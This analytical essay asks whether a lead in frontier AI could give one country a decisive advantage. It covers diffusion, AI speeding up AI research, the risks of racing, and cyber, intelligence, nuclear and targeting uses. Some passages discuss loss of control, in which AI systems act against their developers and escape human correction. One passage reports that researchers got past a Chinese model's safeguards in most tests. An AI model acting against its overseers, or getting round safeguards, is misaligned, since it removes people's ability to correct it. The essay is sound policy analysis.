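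On this evidence, access to AI has spread faster than access to any comparable technology, use has been growing from a low base, and a national gain is still hard to detect. The journalist Derek Thompson, whom Kapoor and Narayanan discuss, concluded in May 2026 that the economy looked as it would if AI were a normal general-purpose technology. Unemployment was below 5%, and even some jobs that seemed easy to automate were growing. That is a fair description of the first few years, but it is too early for either side's forecast to have come true. Under the J-curve, even a technology that later transforms the economy starts weakly, and those who expect rapid growth mostly expect it to begin once AI can do whole jobs.

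### Observations that would tell the two cases apart

What happens inside firms after an AI capability exists would be more useful evidence of how quickly advanced AI will spread than user numbers or benchmark scores. Neither of those measures can settle the question, because both sides expect billions of users and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that models may improve quickly.

| Measure | If AI spreads like electricity | If AI spreads much faster |
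|---|---|---|
| Gains in firms that haven't reorganised | Small | Large |
| Time from a new capability to routine use in ordinary firms | Many years, even as models improve | A year or two, and falling |
| Work done by AI agents | Rises roughly in step with the hours people spend supervising them | Rises while supervision stays flat |
| US productivity growth | Up to about 3% a year | Above 4% for several years |

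The productivity thresholds come from the computer boom, which raised growth to nearly 3% for about a decade, and from the faster of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, which starts at 4.2%. A few years of 3% growth would fit the slow case, but growth of 6% by 2030 would not. AI's effect on productivity would show up late, however, so governments would have to decide how much a frontier lead was worth before they had this evidence.

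The supervision row may give the earliest warning. If one person can oversee ten agents this year and a hundred next year, human checking is not much of a bottleneck. If the ratio stops rising because people keep finding serious mistakes, *Some Simple Economics of AGI* is right that human checking is the last weak link, and better models will help only to the extent that they are easier to check.

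AI could also spread at different speeds in different sectors. Software firms might adopt each new model within weeks while hospitals and courts take twenty years. Premise 2 would then hold for most of the economy but fail in the sectors that write code, defend networks and build AI. A frontier lead of several months could matter a great deal in those sectors, even if it barely changed national output.

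## The case that AI could give one country a decisive advantage

AI companies adopt their own products faster than almost anyone else. If AI speeds up AI development long before it changes hospitals and factories, a small lead at the frontier could grow while the rest of the economy was still adapting. Some people think that the first country to build sufficiently advanced AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), defined this as technological and other advantages large enough for "complete world domination". Economic leadership is a much weaker advantage. Britain led the first industrial revolution but still had to contend with France and Russia.

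People who expect such an advantage can accept Ding's history of steam and electricity. They deny that AI will repeat it, and their reasoning has five steps:

1. One country's AI companies have a small lead.
2. Their AI speeds up the development of its own successors.
3. The lead grows into a large gap in capability.
4. The country turns the gap into economic and military power.
5. With that power it can dominate every rival.

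Few people dispute that American models are somewhat ahead of Chinese ones. Everything after that is in dispute.

### How a small lead could grow

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) quotes the passage and calls the modern version of the idea speculative.

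Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made perhaps the best-known case that such an explosion would settle the contest with China. He wrote in 2024 that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". He compared this to the Gulf War of 1991, in which American-led forces with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in about 100 hours. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence might be just as decisive.

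The case for a decisive advantage makes sense only if technology advances at about ten times its usual pace. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research group Forethought, predict that "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade seems likely" if nobody agrees to slow down (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). At that pace, today's American lead of half a year would be worth about five years of ordinary progress. That is far short of the technological gap in the Gulf War, so the lead would also have to grow to two or three years.

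Tom Davidson, also of Forethought, has asked whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world without fighting. That depends on whether growth speeds up. Suppose a leading country's output after *t* years is 8/(8 − *t*), so that it doubles in four years, again in two more, and again in one more. A rival follows the same path half a year later.

| Year | Leader's output | Rival's output | Leader's size relative to rival |
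|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.94 | 1.06 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.13 |
| 6 | 4 | 3.2 | 1.25 |
| 7 | 8 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| 7.75 | 32 | 10.7 | 3 |

If output doubled every year instead, the leader would always be 1.4 times as large as its rival. With accelerating growth, the same delay turns a 6% lead into a threefold one. The numbers are only an illustration, and the formula must fail before year 8, when it gives infinite output. It also assumes that the rival never shortens its delay by copying from the leader or trading with it.

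Countries that are already far behind have the most to fear from this. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal warns that if AI can rapidly improve itself, middle powers such as India, Japan and the European Union may never catch up. China is better placed, with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity in May 2025.

### AI research done by AI in 2026

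AI companies published far more evidence on self-improvement in 2026 than in any earlier year. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Until June, OpenAI's agents had worked fewer total hours than its human researchers. By mid-August, the agents were working 3.1 working days for every working day of the human researchers.

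According to OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), from November, agents working without help in October completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, four times as much as in August. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers run up bills of $23,000 a day.

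People still direct the work. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed in the six months before September needed at least one human intervention, and researchers hardly used agents for high-level planning. The *Technical primer* from Britain's AI Security Institute likewise notes that people still set the priorities and judge the results. It reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a process that needs no human intervention, and by that definition nobody has achieved it. OpenAI also warns that overall progress probably won't keep up with its measures of activity, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will become bottlenecks.

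For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic to measure how fast the company was progressing. It interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data, including scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

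The estimate is fragile. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it might help competitors, so outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. METR took no payment, but Salvaggio notes that Anthropic was about to go public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion and stood to gain from a story about rapid progress. However, a company trying to impress investors would be unlikely to hide its best evidence.

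Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her reasoning goes like this:

- A model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. If the two used to contribute equally and compute keeps growing as before, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. If algorithms used to contribute twice as much as compute, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three.
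- Better algorithms take both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If these matter equally, the pace rises only with the square root of labour, so AI must be multiplying researchers' labour by between four and nine.
- Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which pushes the figure today to about ten.

Anthropic's employees informally estimate their own speed-up from AI at about 12 times. Cotra finds the match striking, but it is weak confirmation because the labour required depends heavily on the assumed shares of labour and compute in research. If labour counted for 70% and compute for 30%, making algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast would take only 3.7 times the labour. If the shares were reversed, it would take 21 times. People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them, as METR's own 2025 trial with software developers showed.

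The bigger question is whether the acceleration will compound. Cotra thinks it could, and calculates that a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But if AI doubled the speed of research and then stopped improving it, the result would be a one-time boost. An intelligence explosion requires each generation of AI to add more speed than the one before. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of the field, concludes that AI systems can make lasting, useful changes to themselves and sometimes get better at making them, but that no study has yet established reliably accelerating improvement.

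Compute might also limit progress more than Cotra's formula implies, because her formula lets extra labour make up for scarce compute indefinitely. Under the formula that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy, if labour makes up half of research and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, even an unlimited supply of AI researchers would only double the pace at which algorithms improve. If that pace has already risen two- to threefold, as Cotra believes, the ceiling is probably higher, but there may still be one.

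Anthropic takes the possibility seriously. Its safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", defined as roughly double the fastest earlier pace. The company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but added that they might plausibly have already crossed its early-warning threshold.

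### Whether faster research widens the gap

When an American company speeds up, the American lead over China grows only if Chinese companies speed up less. If researchers in both countries become twice as fast, a six-month lead is still six months, but it now contains a year of progress at the old pace. If only the leader doubles its speed, the gap grows each year by another year of progress at the old pace.

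So far, the lag in months has not obviously grown, since the estimates from October and November are close to CAISI's from April. But they come from different people using different methods, so a change of a month or two could easily go undetected. If the estimates are right and the pace of progress has doubled, the capability gap may have widened a good deal while the lag in months stayed the same. METR's lower figure of 1.4 would imply that the gap widened less.

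A wider gap would not necessarily be decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a decisive advantage would more plausibly come from being far ahead, for example at level 30 when a rival was at level 15. They object that believers in a decisive advantage seem to imagine some level of AI that beats everything below it, even the level just before. Level 30 might be unbeatable for somebody with today's AI but quite beatable for somebody with level 29. They also cite work by Brundage and Werner suggesting that extra compute and data bring diminishing returns, which would make it harder to push the frontier forward than to catch up with it.

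A rival could close a gap in model quality very quickly by stealing the leader's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It would then have the same AI as the leader on the day of the theft. On a common five-level scale of cybersecurity, AI companies are at about level 2 or 3, while keeping out a determined and well-resourced state takes level 5. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any quick fix could get companies to level 5 within a few months. The rival would still need chips to run the stolen model, though. China has much less compute than the United States, so it could run far fewer copies, which matters a lot if the gains come from huge numbers of AI researchers working at once. Theft therefore weakens the case for a decisive lead in model quality more than it weakens the case for a decisive lead in compute.

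A rival that couldn't steal the model might sabotage the project or bomb the data centres. Either would hold the leader back but create a much more dangerous crisis.

### Turning a gap into power

The diffusion view applies most directly to the next step, in which the leading country has to use its AI. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, assumes that AGI exists or soon will, and examines what it would do for the country that had it. It concludes that AGI would not automatically make that country dominant. The country would have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives, and in some cases this might not work.

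CNAS lists five mechanisms by which AGI could shift power between the United States and China:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- influence over the information that people around the world see
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control
- political effects that follow from the others

Growth and productive capacity depend on adoption, so Ding's argument applies to them unless AI can carry out the adoption itself. Influence over information depends on people in other countries using the leader's systems, and China competes strongly for those users because it gives models away. Loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and people cannot correct them, would hurt the country that built the AI and probably its rivals too. The political effects could strengthen or weaken the leading country. CNAS recommends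 programmes to cushion the effects on society, which suggests it sees AGI as a possible source of weakness at home.

That leaves military power as the most plausible way to turn an AI lead into a decisive advantage quickly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Ding and Dafoe's argument that countries have rarely turned a new general-purpose technology into military dominance quickly. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones, and slow progress in robotics makes it hard for AI to mass-produce them. Those who agree with Aschenbrenner can reply that superintelligent AI might solve the robotics problem too. But factories take time to build even with perfect plans, and rivals would see them being built.

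The leader would also have to overcome its rivals' nuclear weapons. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang suggest that AI might find an enemy's missile submarines or make missile defence good enough to neutralise that country's deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such schemes, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to get round them.

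It is also unclear who within the country would hold the advantage. Segal points out that private companies hold most of the expertise, and that companies with superintelligence could launch cyberattacks, invent new weapons or seize power themselves. Rendall and colleagues add that an American monopoly could help a would-be dictator inside the United States. The usual argument for racing treats a win for America as a win for American voters, though these are different outcomes.

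### The argument from uncertainty

These doubts make a decisive advantage less likely, but they do not rule it out, and the stakes are so lopsided that a small chance may be enough. Suppose a country counts falling under a rival's domination as a loss of 100, and ordinary second place, of the kind that follows from the diffusion view, as a loss of 2. If *p* is the probability that AI brings a decisive outcome, the expected loss from coming second, or the expected stake, is

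100*p* + 2(1 − *p*).

The stake is 2 if a decisive outcome is impossible, 6.9 if its probability is 5%, and 21.6 if its probability is 20%. These figures are illustrative.

Someone could doubt every disputed step in the chain and still end up in that range. If each of the four steps after the small lead has a 50% chance of following from the last, the whole chain has about a 6% chance. If each has a two-thirds chance, the whole chain has about a 20% chance. The decisive outcome accounts for more than half of the expected stake at any probability above about 2%. So a supporter of the diffusion view who wants to treat AI like electricity would have to be extremely confident that at least one step fails, and the evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI makes it harder to be that confident that the self-improvement step fails.

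A well-known weakness of the argument is that its answer depends on numbers nobody has measured. If the loss from domination is raised to 1,000, a probability of half a per cent adds 5 to the stake, more than twice as much as ordinary second place does. If a government reasoned this way about every remote danger, whoever could describe the worst one would decide its policy. The probability has to come from evidence about the steps, and there is currently substantial evidence about only one of them, the speeding up of AI research.

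Even if the stake of 21.6 were well founded, whether racing is worthwhile would also depend on how much it raises the chance of winning and on its other effects.

### What racing does to the risk of catastrophe

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a government that races to build superintelligence because of its power must also count the risks that power creates. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, rivals have a strong reason to attack before anyone gets it. It would also be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe if its developers lost control of it. Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that a rival may overtake the country that started the race, that the race may cause a war, and that everybody may lose control of the AI.

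Suppose racing raises a country's chance of winning by 30 percentage points, and that a catastrophe shared by all countries also counts as a loss of 100.

| Chance of a decisive outcome | Expected stake | Gain from racing | Extra risk of catastrophe that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 points |
| 5% | 6.9 | 2.1 | 2.1 points |
| 20% | 21.6 | 6.5 | 6.5 points |

An increase of 6.5 points in the risk of catastrophe may be larger than it sounds. If only AI powerful enough to be decisive could cause the catastrophe, all the extra risk must come from the 20% of cases in which AI is that powerful. Racing would then have to add about 32 points of risk in those cases to cancel its benefit. Supporters of racing can fairly argue that this threshold is harder to reach than the table suggests.

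Two considerations make the test easier to meet. Human extinction may be worse than domination by a rival, possibly much worse, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest. If it is twice as bad, 16 points are enough. Some of the danger also exists even if AI could never give one country a decisive advantage. A government might attack because it wrongly believed that its rival was about to win, and AI could still escape human control.

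Gan's scenario gives a rough idea of the possible result, although it concerns three companies, not two countries. In it, one company that slows down alone cuts the chance of catastrophe by 18 points, which is more than 16 but less than 32. The case for holding back alone therefore depends on how much worse extinction is than losing. If all three slow down together, the chance falls by 69 points and none of them loses its place in the race, so joint restraint is much better under either valuation.

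Supporters of racing also reply that a lead can make AI safer. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to build up a "healthy lead" and then use part of it for safety work at the critical moment. Amodei's proposals share this idea, and it fits Armstrong's model. Better models may also help researchers find ways to control AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study AI at each level before the next one arrives. They add that evaluations are of little use if competition keeps developers from stopping when a model fails one. Rendall and colleagues doubt that Washington would use its lead for safety, because the Trump administration has shown little interest in whether superintelligence would do what people intended.

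Self-improvement is the main reason to expect a small lead to become a large one, but it also makes AI harder to supervise. AISI warns that it could outpace people's ability to measure what models can do and to develop safeguards. OpenAI admits that it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hopes the industry will slow down. Aguirre (2025), a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* that AGI would absorb power rather than grant it, so no country could win the race. That conclusion depends on AI being inherently uncontrollable, which many researchers dispute, but a decisive advantage does require someone to stay in control of the AI that provides it.

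The danger of preventive war is harder to judge. Rendall and colleagues give reasons why governments might not attack: officials tend to treat superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China starting a war with another nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. Yet the United States risked nuclear war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba, and clear signs of an intelligence explosion in a rival's data centres might frighten a government just as badly. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips also comes from Taiwan, where the United States and China could already end up fighting.

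Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe as firmly as Aschenbrenner does that AI could give one country a decisive advantage, but they reject the race. If a country tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, they expect its rivals to respond with sabotage, then open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, missile strikes on its data centres. They want governments to make this threat explicit so that nobody tries, much as nuclear powers deter one another, and they call the arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see some promise in it but doubt that it would last. They argue that the threat would work only if rival governments already believed in the danger, and that a mistaken guess about what was going on in a data centre could start a war. Better algorithms and chips would also eventually let countries build the same AI without giant data centres that rivals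 could target.

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has consistently acted as if a decisive advantage were at stake. The United States has allowed Nvidia to sell China its H200 chips under certain conditions, which would make little sense in a race for world domination. CNAS finds that China's AI community cares less about AGI than Silicon Valley does, although AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing. Rendall and colleagues fear that American talk of a race will persuade China to start racing.

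## Military and intelligence uses where the best model may matter

A lead in frontier AI can be very valuable to an army or a spy agency even if it brings nothing close to world domination. Furman thinks most people don't need the best model, but he made an exception for cybersecurity and military espionage. How much such exceptions weaken the diffusion view depends on which jobs need the best model and how long an advantage in them lasts.

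### A test for sensitivity to the best model

The best model matters most when its user has an opponent. A hospital whose software is good enough loses nothing if another hospital buys something better, but a network that kept out last year's attackers may not keep out attackers with a better model. Secrecy adds to the advantage, because a rival can't copy or counter a capability it doesn't know about. Some gains also outlast the lead. A country that uses a few months' lead to steal a weapon design still has the design after its rivals catch up.

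The number of people who have to change how they work also matters. Suppose one country gets a new capability *L* months before its rival, and needs *A* months to put it to use while the rival needs *B*. The leader's advantage lasts for

*L* + *B* − *A* months.

One country might get a new capability six months before its rival. If its army needs 60 months to reorganise around the capability and the rival's army needs 48, the formula gives −6, meaning the rival has it working six months earlier despite getting it later. If its fifty-person hacking team needs one month and the rival's team needs two, the leader is ahead for seven months. A six-month lead is therefore more likely to last in small teams that adopt quickly than in large armies that adopt slowly.

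People most often expect the best model to matter in four areas of military and intelligence work, all of which involve an opponent.

| | Would the rival notice? | What outlasts the lead | Who has to change how they work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Often not for months | Stolen data and hidden access | Small teams of specialists |
| Intelligence | Seldom | Secrets already learned | Few people for collection, thousands for analysis |
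| Nuclear forces | Partly, since new sensors and interceptors are hard to hide | Little, unless one side attacks | Few operators, but someone has to build the sensors |
| Command and targeting | Yes, once fighting starts | The result of a short war | Most of the armed forces |

### Cyber operations

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and decided not to release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company instead gave the model to Apple, Google, Microsoft and eight other launch partners, and to more than 40 further organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair their code before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use. The model found one flaw that had been in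 OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

Outside checks matter because a company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is also advertising it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploiting flaws, and puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. In May, 21 notable organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, but spending on the search had probably risen sharply too. In curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program whose maintainers had already checked the code with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantage in finding flaws is that it raises fewer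 false alarms and judges the severity of flaws better, which saves experts' time.

Chinese developers needed roughly five months to produce a model comparable to Mythos Preview. In July, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on 41 tasks in which the most serious outcome was running arbitrary code on the target. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the best American models did so in 20 tasks on average. In August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, a study for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, had strong abilities to build complete attacks by itself. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared GLM-5.3 with the closed frontier on Epoch AI's index and found a lag of 6-7 months.

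The lag between leading open-weight models and the frontier in cyber skills may be shrinking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months in mid-2026, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. But the leading models keep improving. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that the two OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, had broken into a much better defended network in every completed run. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Any one hacking skill therefore seems to stay exclusive to the leading models for about half a year, while they acquire new ones.

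Defenders can use the same model first, and Glasswing gives the best evidence of how much that helps. By late May Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to the company's progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Fixing them was harder, and the maintainers of open-source software, many of them volunteers, had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. A fix took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow its reports. Anthropic expected many more fixes, since developers usually get 90 days to make them. Companies repairing their own code went faster, making more than 2,100 fixes in three weeks with a less capable model that was on general sale. The value of going first therefore depends on how quickly thousands of organisations repair and update their software, which is a problem of diffusion.

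A security fix can help attackers, because studying it may reveal the flaw before users have installed the update. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, used GLM-5.3 to take advantage of this delay against six successive versions of Firefox, at a computing cost of about $1,000 each. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed, and the setup cost far more than the attacks. Still, giving defenders a head start is less effective if attackers can use each fix to find the flaw before users install it.

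The United States kept its advantage while Mythos Preview was off the market, because American companies had the model throughout and Anthropic was discussing its offensive and defensive uses with the government. The restriction kept the model itself from criminals and foreign agencies during the months before a downloadable equivalent appeared. Sharing it with defenders did reduce the advantage in one respect, since American spies can no longer use a flaw once Apple or Microsoft repairs it. In June Anthropic accepted that trade-off on a larger scale by giving about 150 more organisations access (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

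Z.ai also held back, delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to strengthen its safety controls and at first giving only selected security partners access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano and colleagues later used simple methods to get round the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, and nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded. Fasano's team works for a competitor, but Ament and colleagues also met no refusals in their experiments.

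Washington had fewer options as a result. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that in June the Trump administration was still debating how to release two newer Anthropic models. By September, withholding a model would have protected very little unless it was better at hacking than GLM-5.3, and even then it would probably have given defenders only months of extra time.

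### Intelligence

Signals intelligence shows how much a secret advantage can be worth. In the First World War, British codebreakers read German radio messages and tracked German ships and submarines. They also broke Germany's diplomatic codes and read the Zimmermann telegram, in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. Its publication helped bring the United States into the war. *Engines of Power* cites an assessment that radio intelligence was the most important factor in defeating the German submarines. Such advantages can last for years, because a country that trusts its codes has no reason to change them.

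AI could help intelligence agencies collect information in much the same way, since much of this work now consists of breaking into networks. The half-year lead in hacking applies here too, but an agency that gets in unnoticed may keep reading for years after the lead has gone. A foreign ministry with a good model can look for weaknesses in its own network before a rival finds them, but it can't protect information that a rival has already read.

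Analysis, making sense of what an agency has collected, depends on the best model when the important material is rare. Suppose an agency intercepts a million messages, of which 100 matter. One model catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, so analysts have to read about 10,090 messages. A better model catches the same 90 but wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest, leaving about 1,090 to read. The first model gives analysts about nine times as much to read, although the two models' scores on an ordinary benchmark would look close, at 99% and 99.9%.

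The second-best model, however, would translate the messages nearly as well. Thousands of analysts would also have to learn when to trust the results, and they work on classified networks that get the newest models late. Kahl and Mitre complain about this delay. An advantage in analysis probably depends more on how fast an agency changes its habits than on having a model that is a few months ahead, but this is mostly a guess because agencies publish so little about their results.

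Holding a model back from public release would hardly reduce an agency's advantage in either kind of work, because the agency can get the model privately. It might even increase the advantage, since the agency's targets would have weaker tools to protect themselves.

### Nuclear forces

A country has a secure second strike if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack to devastate the attacker. Nobody then gains by striking first. AI might undermine this by finding submarines and mobile missile launchers in large amounts of sonar and satellite data, which is one of the ways Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think it could neutralise a rival's deterrent. Even before today's AI, Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that more accurate missiles and better sensors were making nuclear forces easier to destroy.

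But the attacker needs to be nearly perfect. Suppose a country has five submarines at sea and its enemy has a 90% chance of finding and sinking each one. The chance of sinking all five is 0.9⁵, or 59%, which leaves a 41% chance that at least one survives to fire its missiles. Even at 99% per submarine, the attacker has a 5% chance of losing several cities. Britain normally keeps only one submarine on patrol, so the same 90% chance would leave it with a 10% chance of keeping its deterrent.

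The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that each submarine must be found separately. A new detection method might expose all of them at once, and five would then be little safer than one. The attacker would still need ships, aircraft or missiles close enough to strike them together, which a better model doesn't supply.

Mobile launchers on land are hard to target because they can move while a missile is in flight. If a launcher drives at 60 kilometres an hour and a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, the launcher could be anywhere within 30 kilometres of where the attacker saw it. If one warhead disables everything within three kilometres, covering that circle takes about 100 warheads, even if a model recognises the launcher instantly. To use fewer, the attacker would have to follow the launcher continuously and redirect the missile in flight, or predict the launcher's route,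 so it would need sensors watching the whole time.

Fearon's reply that countermeasures could defeat such schemes is strongest here because the preparations would be slow and partly visible. Building satellites, undersea sensors and interceptors takes years. In that time, the other country could use its own AI to find out what gives its submarines away, then change their patrols, build decoys or add missiles. It could also prepare for an attack on its communications, as Britain does by giving its submarine captains sealed instructions from the prime minister in case they lose contact with the government.

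Fear of such a capability could do harm even before anyone has it. In a 2018 RAND paper, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn argued that AI's effect on nuclear strategy depends at least as much on what adversaries believe it can do as on what it can do. A government that thought its submarines were becoming easier to find might prepare to launch its missiles more quickly, which would make a false alarm more dangerous.

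A six-month lead in general models would therefore be unlikely to produce a usable first strike, and any advantage would last only until the rival adapted. But a lasting breakthrough in detection would raise the stakes above those of any other military use. A company's decisions about public release would matter little, because navies and space agencies keep the necessary data secret. What companies say their models can do might matter more than who can use them, because officials' fears depend partly on those claims.

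### Command and targeting in the Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used Maven, a targeting system made by the software company Palantir. The Pentagon had started the Maven project in 2017 to pick out objects in drone video. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

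That is one target every 86 seconds. At that rate, checking becomes the bottleneck, and a commander in a hurry will feel pressure to shorten it. Officers may still have checked the targets, since 21 of them on 12-hour shifts could give each one 15 minutes, and planners may have prepared many of the targets before the war.

One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the city of Minab. People dispute what part AI played. According to Newsweek, American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know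 what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026).

If the officials are right, a slightly better model would probably not have saved the children. A better model would not fix a record that wrongly describes a building unless it also had recent images and someone acted on the discrepancy. The remedies would be fresher data and officers who have time to listen to warnings. If the software failed to use evidence it had, the quality of the model would matter more.

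The war also provides little evidence of what a frontier lead is worth against an equally strong opponent. The United States had far better aircraft, satellites and munitions than Iran, and would have had them even with last year's AI model. The government was also not choosing its AI supplier purely on quality. Segal points out that the Pentagon, after a dispute with Anthropic over AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, labelled the company a supply chain risk even while Claude was supporting the operations in Iran. One plausible reading is that a model is hard to remove once it is part of a military system, which would also make it hard to replace with a rival's newer model.

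An advantage in targeting can therefore last for years, but it depends mainly on connecting sensors, commanders and weapons, and only partly on having the best model. The defender can move or hide its forces, put out decoys and use AI to see which of its sites are easiest to find, but it can't fix its exposure the way a software company fixes a flaw. Holding back a model's public release would make almost no difference, because armed forces buy their models by contract. A company's refusal to allow particular military uses could make more difference, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about such a refusal.

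### What it takes to adopt a military technology

Ding and Dafoe's study of electricity is a warning against judging military AI by its most dramatic uses. Around 1900 many people expected electricity to produce a war-winning weapon. A magazine predicted in 1911 that by 1950 "devastating waves of electricity" would consume everything in their path. Death rays never appeared, but electricity improved many other things, including searchlights, telephones and the aiming of ships' guns, and it helped factories make weapons in huge quantities. Britain had 154 military aircraft when the First World War began and was building 30,000 a year by the end.

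These changes took decades. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to fully integrate it into its operations, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, but radar became important only in the 1940s. On the same timetable, counting from the early 2010s, AI's largest military effects might not arrive until the 2050s. *Engines of Power* treats this date as uncertain, since AI differs from electricity and adoption may be getting faster. Maven's use in Iran shows that AI can affect a war long before then, but it does not yet show that AI has changed which countries win wars.

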